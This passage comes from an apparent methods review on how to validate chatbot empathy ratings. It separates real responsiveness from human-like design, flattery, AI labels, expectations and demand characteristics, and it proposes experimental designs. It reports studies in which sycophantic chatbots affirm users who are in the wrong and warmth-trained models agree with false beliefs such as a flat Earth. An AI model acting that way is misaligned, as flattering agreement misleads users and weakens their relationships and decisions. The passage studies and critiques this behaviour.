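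Mao and colleagues report ratios of 0.62 for perceived intelligence and anthropomorphism, 0.71 for intelligence and trust, and 0.87 for anthropomorphism and trust. The last ratio meets the 0.90 cutoff but not the stricter 0.85 one. A model in which anthropomorphism and trust correlated perfectly also fitted significantly worse, so they treat the two as distinct but closely related. This second test is lenient, though, because it only rules out that the two are identical.

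The wording may explain much of the overlap. Mao and colleagues adapted the anthropomorphism and trust scales from the same study of a self-driving car, and people answered both from 0 to 10. For one anthropomorphism item, people rated how well the system could "plan and choose the best translation options available". For a trust item, they rated how much they trusted it to translate accurately. Someone would be unlikely to rate one high and the other low, and neither item has much to do with seeming human.

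The ratio assumes that all the items of a scale reflect the attribute equally strongly, which the invented scale above clearly violates. In *HTMT2*, Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) consider this assumption unlikely to hold in most studies and propose a modified version of the ratio that relaxes it.

Pooling ratings of very different systems can also inflate the ratio, as it may have shaped the two clusters in PETS, so researchers should calculate the ratio separately for each version. A low ratio doesn't rule out confounding, because people who can distinguish empathy from human-likeness may still rate a chatbot as slightly more empathetic when it has a face.

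### What human-like design does to ratings

Experiments that vary a chatbot's design can test cause and effect in a way that correlations can't. In the second study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2,400 people in six countries each chatted with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The researchers varied the chatbot's design and sociability separately. The human-like design included a name such as Alex, a human emoji, casual language and uneven response times. Sociability meant warmth, empathy and follow-up questions.

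Users rated the version with both features 0.39 points more humanlike, on a five-point scale, than the version with neither. The human-like design alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone 0.18. The combined version also raised most of the other ratings, including empathy, but not intelligence, competence or consciousness. Because that version's instructions asked for empathy, the rise in empathy ratings can't be attributed to human-likeness. The version with only the human-like design is more informative for checking an empathy scale, though even that version changed the wording of the replies a little.

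The effects on behavior were less consistent. Users sent more messages to the combined version, by 0.25 standard deviations, perhaps partly because it wrote more and they wrote more back. Seeming more human did not make the chatbot more trusted overall. In a game where users could entrust points to the chatbot, they gave the most and least humanlike versions almost the same number.

The effects also differed by country. In Brazil, human-like versions made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, trust it and see it as a friend. In Japan, the human-like design without the added sociability made people less inclined to do all three. Each version was tested on only about 100 people per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. Still, a company that has shown that a name and photo don't distort its empathy scale in Brazil would need to check again in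 Japan.

Seitz (2024) found in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* that expressions of feeling can also backfire. In the first of three experiments, 355 people imagined having chest pain and consulted a scripted chatbot. All versions asked the same questions and gave the same possible diagnoses, but some added a few empathetic lines. Participants gave ratings on seven-point scales.

| Added lines | Warmth | Authenticity |
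|---|---|---|
| None | 4.22 | 5.45 |
| "I can empathize well with your situation now" | 4.91 | 4.42 |
| "I am sorry to hear that" | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| "I will give my best to help you" | 4.78 | 4.90 |

Warmth was associated with more trust and inauthenticity with less. These effects roughly canceled out, so the added lines had no significant overall effect on trust. An empathy scale would not have shown the loss of authenticity, because when Seitz showed recordings of the same conversations to 177 other people, they rated all three kinds of added line as more empathic than none. The offer of help scored highest on empathy, though not significantly higher than the other two, and it reduced authenticity about half as much as the claim to empathize did.

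In the second experiment, Seitz gave the chatbots a name, Jan, and a photo of a male physician. On average, they seemed warmer but less authentic than the nameless chatbots in the first experiment. In the third, 361 people watched a text conversation with a human physician who used nearly the same lines. These lines made the physician seem warmer and no less authentic, so the words alone don't explain why the chatbots seemed less authentic. Seitz's chatbots followed a script, and people may find the same words less fake from a fluent modern system. A study could easily test this by adding a question or two about authenticity.

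Designers can also misjudge what will seem human. In *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), a language model wrote 2,240 conversations in which the chatbot showed companion-like behaviors, such as validating the user, describing its own emotions or calling the user "my darling". In the larger of two studies, 3,646 people in four countries read some of these conversations. They rated chatbots with companion-like behavior slightly less likable and slightly less humanlike than chatbots without it. Claims of a relationship with the user lowered the ratings most consistently. The average differences were only 0.04 and 0.06 points on five-point scales, and participants read the conversations without taking part in them. Someone who had chosen a companion app might like being called "darling". But researchers who write a "human-like" version of a chatbot need to confirm that users see it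 that way.

### Crossing style with response quality

The most convincing test of an empathy scale varies human-like style and reply quality independently, which requires four versions of a chatbot.

1. The researchers prepare replies at two levels of quality. The good ones address what the user meant. The poor ones are just as friendly but regularly get the point slightly wrong.
2. They add the style in a separate step. The human-like versions get a name, a photo and first-person feeling words, and the plain versions get none of these. This step must not add or remove anything about the user's situation, or flatter the user more in one style than in the other.
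3. They remove the style from a sample of replies and ask outside raters how well each one fits what the user wrote. The gap between good and poor replies should be the same for both styles.
4. They randomly assign users to the four versions and tell everyone the same thing about who or what writes the replies, since that information can change ratings by itself.
5. After the conversation, users complete the empathy scale and then a few Godspeed items. If the human-like style didn't raise the Godspeed ratings, the researchers need a better version of it before they can draw any conclusion about the scale.

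The researchers don't have to adjust for human-likeness in this design. Each level of quality appears equally often in both styles, so the name or photo can't account for the average difference between good and poor replies. That difference does include any effect the good replies had by making the chatbot seem more human. The table uses invented means to show four patterns that PETS scores might follow.

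| Pattern | Plain, poor replies | Plain, good replies | Human-like, poor replies | Human-like, good replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores follow the replies | 40 | 60 | 42 | 62 |
| Scores follow the style | 40 | 43 | 58 | 61 |
| Scores follow both | 40 | 55 | 50 | 65 |
| Style hides poor replies | 40 | 60 | 58 | 62 |

If scores vary with the replies, human-likeness isn't a serious rival explanation for differences between these versions. If they vary with the style, the company can't use the scale as evidence that its chatbot responds well, because adding a photo raises scores six times as much as getting the user's point. Someone who claims only that users felt understood could argue that people may really feel better understood by a chatbot called Alex, but they would need other evidence, such as Alex's users having to correct its misunderstandings less often.

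When empathy scores depend on both how empathetic an AI's replies are and how human it seems, the scale can still be used to compare versions that share a style. For example, a company can test new replies under the old name and photo, then introduce a new name and photo later.

The last pattern is easy to overlook because good replies still score 12 points higher than poor ones on average. The difference is 20 points in the plain style but only 4 in the human-like style. The scale works for a plain chatbot but nearly fails for a companion app, where a user who gets poor replies may have the most to lose. Researchers should report the mean scores for all four versions, and a company that sells a human-like chatbot should judge the scale by the two human-like versions.

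## Separating perceived empathy from flattery and general liking

A chatbot can also get a high empathy score by agreeing with its users. Someone who wants to cut off their sister may well rate a chatbot as more empathetic if it praises the idea than if it asks what they would miss, because it is pleasant to be told you are right.

### The halo effect

Psychologists speak of a halo effect when one overall impression drives a person's ratings of several separate attributes. A user who enjoyed a conversation may give the chatbot high marks for understanding, trustworthiness and accuracy without considering each in turn. A rough model of a single rating is

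rating = what the user noticed about the attribute + *h* × overall liking + error

If *h* is 0.5 and a new version raises liking by one point, its ratings for understanding, trust and quality each rise by half a point, even if users noticed no difference in any of the three. The company could then announce three findings when it has found only that people liked the new version more.

Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can easily make users like the system more. It can also raise ratings more directly. Someone who is sure their sister behaved badly will take a chatbot's agreement as evidence that it understood the facts and reasoned well about them. That user has a reason for each rating, so this isn't a halo effect, but the reason is bad if the user has the facts wrong.

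Researchers can check for a halo effect by asking users to rate something identical in both versions, such as reply speed. If users rate the agreeable version as faster, liking is affecting their other ratings too. A low heterotrait-monotrait ratio between empathy and liking wouldn't rule this out, since people can distinguish two attributes and still let one influence how they rate the other.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

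*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one of them, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded someone, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to a 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one version of the chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. The table compares the ratings people gave afterward, on seven-point scales for most questions and from 0 to 7 for trust.

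| Rating | Agreeing version minus disapproving version | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| My behavior was right | +1.03 | +25% |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | +0.43 | +8% |
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | +0.45 | +9% |
| I would use it again for similar questions | +0.61 | +13% |

The chatbot's ratings rose together, as they would with a halo effect. Performance questions included whether it was "meticulous", and questions about morals included whether it was "truthful". Both versions ran on the same model, and taking the user's side doesn't make a chatbot more meticulous. Participants also described the agreeing version as objective about as often as they did the disapproving one.

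It is harder to say how much harm the agreeing version did in these conversations, because only one side of each conflict was present and some participants may have been in the right, with little to apologize for. The other two experiments avoid this problem. In them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. People who read an agreeing reply rated themselves more in the right than those who read a disapproving one, by 2.07 points in one experiment and 1.55 in the other, and their willingness to make amends was more than a point lower in both. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply.

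A company that chose between these two chatbots by users' ratings of quality and trust would release the one that left people less willing to apologize. Developers also train models on users' ratings, and Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already made models more sycophantic. The 11 models they tested, from 2024 and 2025, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

The experiments have no neutral chatbot, because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. The difference in ratings might therefore come partly from people marking down a chatbot that had called their behavior unacceptable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a neutral chatbot, whose replies went through a second step in which a language model removed any validating language. The study randomly assigned 391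 people to discuss a personal situation with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. The sycophantic chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support, which covered understanding and care, and 0.73 higher for recognizing users' strengths. The difference for practical advice and new perspectives was only 0.07 and was not significant.

Disapproval can't explain this result, and neither can a pure halo effect, which would also have raised the rating for advice. In a further experiment, 500 people talked briefly with each of three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Flattery seems to distort ratings of understanding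 more than ratings of usefulness, which is a particular problem for perceived-empathy scales.

### Measuring flattery with its own scale

Researchers could measure sycophancy separately and see how it relates to perceived empathy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy. The researchers wrote 30 items covering nine possible aspects of it, drawing on earlier research and on dictionary definitions such as "obsequious flattery". Then 291 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and someone under stress, and rated the chatbot. The chatbots disagreed with users so rarely that the items about disagreement were not useful. The researchers dropped the items about sincerity because they gave erratic results in the analysis.

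The next two samples, of 291 and 295 people, used conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. Analysis of the second sample reduced the scale to eight items in three clusters. The third sample broadly confirmed this structure, although one measure of fit fell slightly outside the usual limit. The scale easily distinguished the two kinds of chatbot, with a gap of 2.32 standard deviations in the second sample. In the items, "A" is the user. Cells with two figures give the correlation in the second sample, then the third.

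| Part | Example item | Correlation with empathy | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical Agreement (3 items) | "Supported A's viewpoint" | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness (3 items) | "Showed excessive flattery" | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement (2 items) | "Appeared excited to engage with A" | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 |
| Whole scale | | 0.32, 0.24 | −0.08, −0.11 |

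Readers trusted a fawning chatbot less and did not mistake its fawning for empathy. The published correlations imply that, among chatbots readers found equally agreeable, the more fawning ones got somewhat lower empathy ratings (partial correlations of −0.16 and −0.28). But readers gave higher empathy ratings to chatbots that took the user's side, perhaps because they count agreement as part of empathy, or because chatbots instructed to agree also sounded warmer. The total score hides this contrast, so anyone using the scale should report fawning, agreement and excitement separately. Excitement is the oddest of the three, since a chatbot can be enthusiastic about a conversation while correcting everything the user says.

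The scale was tested on bystanders, so it can't show whether users notice flattery aimed at themselves. Rehani and colleagues suspect that users notice it less, because someone who agrees with you seems sensible. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, found a similar split in an experiment with 224 people. When a chatbot paid compliments and shifted its position toward the user's, people trusted it less and found it less authentic, but when it shifted its position in a neutral tone, trust and perceived authenticity both rose.

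Even people outside the conversation often fail to notice when a reply endorses the user's view. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. They classified what the replies did as soothing the person, reframing the situation or endorsing the person's view of it. The model endorsed more and reframed less than it did by default when instructed to reply as a close friend, and did the reverse when instructed to reply as a therapist. Lay raters found the two kinds of reply about equally helpful and desirable. By majority vote, they also spotted only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified. A company that relied on lay ratings would therefore have little reason to prefer either version, even though the friend version is much more likely to tell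 an angry person that their anger is justified.

### What a warning changes

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether warning users about flattery helps them resist it. In the study, 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict with the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI, which had no detectable effect on any outcome. A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with the added statement that this harms relationships and well-being. The table gives the effects of the two warnings in standard deviations, compared with no label.

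| Outcome | Warning about sycophancy | Warning that also mentions harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

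The title is a little too confident. The effects on people's belief that they were right were nearly as large as those on perceived objectivity, and the data are compatible with reductions in that belief of up to about 0.2. The researchers had decided in advance to call an effect negligible only if they could rule out one as large as 0.15, so this result is inconclusive. The evidence is better for willingness to repair the relationship, where they could rule out a benefit of that size from the stronger warning.

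Trust fell, but there was no clear sign that people were resisting the advice. A drop in trust ratings is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has less influence on its users. Researchers studying influence need to measure it directly, for example by asking people before and after the conversation how far they think they were in the right.

Neither warning reliably changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt. That makes sense, since a person can know that a chatbot agrees with everyone and still enjoy it. Three of the six items used to measure these feelings asked how much the chatbot made people feel validated, affirmed or accepted. A chatbot that takes the user's side will score well on those three items whether or not it has understood the user, so researchers who want to measure feeling understood should score those items separately.

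### The cost of training for warmth

Developers who optimize for perceived warmth may get less accurate answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, making the style warmer but keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer. They then asked the original and warmer models questions with known answers.

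On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. On medical questions, the increase was 8.6 points. The overall increase was larger when users needed support, averaging 11.9 points when they expressed sadness with their question. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user felt down and thought the Earth was flat. The warm model sympathized and agreed, while the original explained that the Earth is a sphere.

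Training alone doesn't explain the errors, because accuracy stayed about the same or improved when the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test. A company could therefore see a higher warmth rating and no loss of ability on the usual tests, and release a version that is more likely to mislead sad users.

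Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested five models from 2024 and don't claim that every way of making a model warmer has this effect. Instructing models to be warm, rather than training them to be, produced smaller and less consistent losses. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. Whether or not that works, a rise in perceived warmth or empathy should prompt checking accuracy on questions where the user is upset and mistaken.

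### When the user is right

Agreement is often the correct response. If someone who has left a violent partner asks whether leaving was selfish, a good helper will say no, and a chatbot that looked for the other side of the story would do harm. High ratings for agreement in such a case don't mean the scale is faulty. But the Social Sycophancy Scale can't distinguish warranted from unwarranted agreement, because "Supported A's viewpoint" adds to the score whether or not A was right.

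One clinician in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) said the situation needed validation, but others objected to a chatbot that "just keeps agreeing" and wanted it to move on to challenge and accountability. Cadena and colleagues hold a similar view, that a real alliance requires challenge. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions and found that about 10% were positive about ChatGPT's sycophancy or related behavior, with some people describing it as real emotional support.

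*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) concludes that better detectors won't help until someone specifies where legitimate support ends. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) treats that limit as a matter of degree, with appropriate validation at one point on a scale and excessive validation further along. But the limit can't depend on degree alone, because even mild agreement is wrong if the user is about to stop taking a medicine they need.

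Separating the user's feelings from the user's claims is more useful. *FIGS*, a set of tests for chatbots (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a user whose peers have just humiliated them for believing that the Earth is flat. A good reply is sympathetic about the humiliation but still makes clear that the Earth isn't flat. In the replies that Chi and colleagues analyzed, soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a model doesn't have to agree with people to comfort them.

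### Scenarios that call for disagreement

FIGS is good source material for checking a perception scale. Each of its 500 scenarios gives a simulated user five messages to press the chatbot for a particular answer. FIGS explains its scoring with the example of a team lead who is frustrated that a colleague missed a deadline and suspects it was deliberate. The chatbot should acknowledge the frustration but maintain that nothing proves intent, even if the user insists. If the user then shows it a message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose, the chatbot should accept that the user was right.

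Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models, using a language model to score the conversations for sycophancy and, separately, for how well the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure and to become cold when told to put accuracy first. These scores don't measure how users would rate the same conversations, so a company would have to collect user ratings as well.

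1. The researchers write scenarios in pairs, with the same person and the same feelings. In one of each pair the facts support the user, and in the other they don't. Outside judges confirm which is which before anyone rates a chatbot.
2. They prepare three versions of the chatbot. One is warm and always agrees, one is warm but disagrees when it should, and one is cold and disagrees when it should. They read a sample of conversations to make sure that each version behaves as intended.
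3. They randomly assign people to a version and a scenario, and have them complete the empathy scale after the conversation.
4. They compare how the scale ranks the versions in the two kinds of scenario.

In this invented example, two scales give the same results when the user is right but differ when the user is wrong.

| Version | User is right, both scales | User is wrong, scale A | User is wrong, scale B |
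|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, always agrees | 74 | 75 | 60 |
| Warm, disagrees when it should | 73 | 56 | 70 |
| Cold, disagrees when it should | 48 | 40 | 44 |

Both scales distinguish warm versions from cold ones. On scale A, however, the warm and honest version scores 17 points lower when it has to disagree with the user, and the gap between it and the flatterer grows from 1 point to 19. Scale A may still be accurate if the company claims only that users felt understood, because people may really feel less understood by someone who contradicts them. But the company can't use it to decide which version responds better. Scale B is the safer choice for that decision because the honest version scores highest on it when the user is wrong.

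An ordinary study could easily miss the difference. If the user is wrong in only one conversation in ten, the flatterer averages 74.1 on scale A and the honest version 71.3, which looks like a small but real advantage in empathy. Researchers should include enough scenarios that call for disagreement to report those results separately.

People playing a role also have less at stake than people with a real problem, and may take correction better. A company whose scale passes should repeat the check with users' own conflicts, as Cheng and colleagues did. Judges who haven't seen the ratings should sort the conversations by whether the chatbot had good reason to disagree. The judges will hear only the user's side, so they should be able to mark a case as unclear.

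## Controlling for labels, expectations and demand characteristics

Two people can read the same reply and rate it differently because one of them thinks a person wrote it. Ratings also depend on what people expected beforehand and on which answer they think the researchers want. Studies often don't separate these three influences, although each needs a different control.

Suppose a company invites users to try "our new caring AI companion" and then asks how much the companion cared about them. Some users give it a lower rating because it is an AI, which is a label effect. Some have only used bad chatbots, so they expect little and are pleasantly surprised. Others notice the word "caring", which is a demand characteristic (a cue about the answer researchers expect), and give the answer the company seems to want.

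The concept of demand characteristics comes from Orne, who argued in 1962 that people in a study generally want to help the experimenter and look for clues about how to do so. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* (2023), quote his remark that when a test is given twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected". Participants get the same hint when a study measures their loneliness before and after a week with a chatbot.

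Corneille and Lush distinguish between noticing the hypothesis, wanting to comply with it, and the way a person complies. Some people fake the expected answer, but others come to have the expected experience. A user who reads that a chatbot is caring may therefore feel cared for and report the feeling accurately. A company could then truthfully say that users felt cared for, but it would be wrong to credit the chatbot's replies.

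### The same reply under two labels

An early label experiment, *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), gave people replies from an AI or a human, with true or false labels. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt more heard by the AI's replies, but the advantage disappeared when they believed an AI had written them. With truthful labels, the AI and the humans did equally well, so a study that used only truthful labels would have missed two effects that canceled out.

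Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, which had 725 participants, they told some that they were paired with an AI and the rest that they were paired with another participant. Everyone described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply that an AI had written. People who thought it came from a person rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the experiment with a different model and found a difference of 0.47, but only 272 people remained after exclusions, so the true figure could easily be as low as 0.34.

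Labels lower some ratings more than others. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,050 people rated medical advice. Advice labeled as human scored 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy than advice labeled as AI (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42), but the label made no difference to how comprehensible people found it. Rubin and colleagues found that the label's effect on empathy ratings came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. A scale with many items about caring is probably more sensitive to the label than one about understanding.

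Telling people that a human worked with the AI may not raise empathy ratings much. Medical advice labeled as the joint work of a human and an AI scored no higher for empathy than advice from an AI alone. In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people who suspected that an AI had helped with a supposedly human reply felt less empathy and support from it. Zhao's smaller replication found no significant effect of this kind.

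People also act on the label before they have read anything. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Study*, participants in the research by Rubin and colleagues were willing to wait days for a human reply when they could have had a chatbot's immediately. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants in four studies picked a human to reply to them 57% to 62% of the time, as *The AI empathy paradox* reports, yet rated the AI's replies higher. People choosing a source in advance can only go by expectations, so these choices and the later ratings measure different things.

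### When low expectations help

An AI label can also raise scores if the question asks people to compare the experience with what they expected. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) asked 499 people how much capacity for empathy they expected from humans and from AI. The averages on a seven-point scale were 6.18 for humans and 2.77 for AI. Everyone then talked to the same GPT-4o chatbot about a recent unpleasant encounter. The researchers told some people that it was an AI and others that it was a trained hotline worker.

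Afterward, people rated its empathy from 0 (less than expected) through 50 (as expected) to 100 (more than expected). The "AI" averaged 71.9 and the "hotline worker" 65.5. In another experiment, with 294 people, the averages were 59.3 and 50.1. Those participants did not rate their expectations first, so questions about expectations can't have caused the difference.

These results are compatible with those of Rubin and colleagues. Suppose one user expects an empathy level of 3 from an AI and experiences a 7, while another expects an 8 from a person and experiences an 8. The person scores one point higher on a plain empathy question, but the AI scores much higher on a question about exceeding expectations. A company could raise its chatbot's score on the second question just by advertising it more modestly.

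Another possible explanation is that some people may have doubted that the hotline worker was human, and a reply that pretends to come from a person might well disappoint them. The 294 participants also rated the AI's support as more effective, by 0.33 standard deviations, but the items were about whether they could "really count on this form of support". An AI is available at any hour, so people may count on it more without finding it more empathetic.

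Labels can also change feelings that an empathy scale doesn't measure. In a simulation by Raveendhran and Foulk, 600 people heard a rude supervisor and then a recorded message of support. Those who believed the message came from an AI were 0.44 standard deviations less afraid of being judged and reported less anxiety. When Raveendhran and Foulk later had real people and a real chatbot provide the support, the difference in fear of judgment was about the same, but anxiety, stress and negative mood did not differ significantly. Researchers therefore can't estimate one label effect and subtract it from every score.

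### Describing the chatbot's motives

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment with caring and manipulative motives that Tagesson and Stenseke describe. The 310 participants spent about half an hour with a mental health chatbot. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those who had read that the chatbot cared about users believed what they had read, as did 79% of those who had read that it had no motives, but only 44% of those who had read that it was manipulative.

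Half of the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3 and half used a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. The descriptions had a larger effect with GPT-3, perhaps because it could respond more flexibly to a friendly or suspicious user. The difference in tone between the groups' conversations also grew over time, a problem that Rubin and colleagues avoided in their first study by showing each person a single reply.

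People who perceived a caring motive in the chatbot gave it higher empathy ratings. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of the assigned groups, because users who liked the replies might have concluded from them that the chatbot cared.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings about flattery, which also described a chatbot to its users, but the warnings had no clear effect on how understood and cared for users felt. Warning people about a chatbot's behavior may affect them less than telling them it doesn't care, or the chatbot's constant validation may have outweighed the warning.

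That study's plain AI banner changed no ratings, but this is not evidence against the label effect. Participants without the banner had little reason to think they were talking to a person, and they answered questions about "the AI chatbot". Reminding people of something they already believe is a much weaker manipulation than leading half of them to believe they are talking to a human.

### Nine weeks of true and false labels

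Few label experiments last longer than one conversation. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that combined labels with nine weeks of treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 263 adults with social anxiety to six groups. Five groups took the same online course, and four of these also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week.

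Thirteen therapists, most of them psychology students near the end of their training, wrote the human feedback. An OpenAI model drafted the AI feedback, and a licensed psychologist read every message before it went out but never changed one. The therapists did not know which of their patients believed the feedback came from an AI. The last column shows how sure patients were at the end of treatment that the feedback came from a human, from 0 (certainly an AI) to 100 (certainly a human).

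| Who wrote the feedback | What the researchers told patients | Patients assigned | Average belief at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Human | 45 | 58.3 |
| Therapist | AI | 43 | 30.4 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 34.8 |
| AI | AI | 44 | 22.3 |
| Nobody (self-help) | – | 44 | – |
| Nobody (waiting list) | – | 43 | – |

Before random assignment, 349 trial applicants rated how credible the treatment seemed and how much they expected from it, once imagining feedback from a human and once from an AI. The average score was 35.0 for the human and 30.0 for the AI, with 74% of people rating the human higher and 14% the AI. The two versions differed only in the source they named, which is a strong hint that the answers should differ too. Asking each person about only one source would have avoided this hint.

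Patients in the four feedback groups then completed a six-item alliance questionnaire every week. Their scores rose during treatment, with no detectable effect of either the actual source of the feedback (p = 0.17) or the stated one (p = 0.57). Patients told "AI" scored 0.65 points lower than those told "human", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.86 points lower to 1.57 points higher. Social anxiety fell by similar amounts under both labels.

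The trial is weak evidence that labels stop mattering once treatment begins. The researchers had planned for 480 patients but stopped early with 263. Each combination of source and label had only about 44 people, too few to show much about whether a false label works differently from a true one. The comparison between labels had about 88 people on each side but was still imprecise. A rough calculation from the published statistics does not rule out that an AI label lowers alliance by 0.4 standard deviations, which is more than the label effect on empathy in the first study by Rubin and colleagues.

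Many patients also did not believe the labels. On a 100-point scale of belief that the feedback came from a human, those told "human" averaged 46.5 and those told "AI" averaged 26.5, a difference of only 20 points. Patients who received AI feedback under a human label leaned toward thinking it came from an AI. If the effect on alliance is proportional to belief, a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between people certain the feedback came from a human and people certain it came from an AI would shrink to 0.1 standard deviations here.

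The consent form may have caused some of the doubt, since it required patients to acknowledge that the researchers might mislead them about parts of the treatment. Only 92 people rated their belief, at the end of treatment, and some may have based their ratings on how well it had gone.

The symptom results are also limited because patients who received feedback did not improve detectably more than those who worked alone, although this comparison was imprecise too. If the messages had little effect on symptoms, patients' beliefs about who wrote them could hardly have had much effect either. Expectations can matter in social anxiety, however. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a trial in which patients took escitalopram, and those who thought it was an active placebo responded less than a third as often as those who knew what it was.

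### Why one reply and weeks of treatment may differ

Someone who reads a single reply knows little about its source except the label. After eight messages, a patient also knows whether the writer remembered their exercises and whether the advice worked, so the label may affect their judgment less. That would explain the Swedish result even if neither the trial nor the one-reply experiments were flawed.

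But the studies differ in more than length. Rubin and colleagues asked about empathy in replies to emotional experiences, while the Swedish patients rated their alliance with someone who commented on their homework. If labels mainly affect how people take expressions of care, they might make little difference to homework feedback even in the first week. Suspicion also has more time to grow in a long study. Only 96 of the 176 patients in the feedback groups completed the main symptom questionnaire at the end, and patients put off by the label may not have been among them.

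A study could distinguish these explanations by asking the same people to rate both empathy and alliance after the first message and every week after that. If the label effect on empathy starts at 0.3 and fades while belief in the label stays constant, participants are probably basing their ratings on experience instead of the label. If belief fades too, the manipulation has stopped working. Asking everyone about the source each week would arouse suspicion, so the researchers could ask a different random tenth of participants each time.

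### Who asks and what the study gives away

The easiest control is to have someone other than the chatbot ask the questions. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had 30 people work with a text-based computer and then evaluate it on the same computer, on an identical one or on paper. People who answered on the same computer were more positive about it, and their answers were more alike. A second study, of 30 people with voice-based computers, found the same pattern. The samples were very small and the machines are obsolete, but a modern chatbot that asks "Do you feel that I like you?" gives users more reason to be polite than those computers did. If answers also become more alike, the scale will be worse at distinguishing satisfied users from dissatisfied ones.

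Human interviewers may bias answers more than computer interviewers do. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to please or appease an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer. *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) describes 450 interviews in Bangalore, in which people were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. Users who fill in a questionnaire alone, as Woebot's did, face no interviewer, but they may still feel watched by the bot if the questions appear in its chat window. A separate web page that doesn't use the chatbot's name or voice is better. A company can measure the difference by randomly assigning users to answer in the chat or on the page.

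Other cues remain after the questions are moved. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) warns that researchers often leave them uncontrolled because they think computerized studies are immune. A cover story should be true but broader than the hypothesis. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) recruited people for research on how they use AI writing tools and didn't mention the warning whose effect it was testing. A chatbot company could invite people to a study of conversations about everyday problems without mentioning empathy. Each person should also see only one version, since anyone who sees two will look for the difference.

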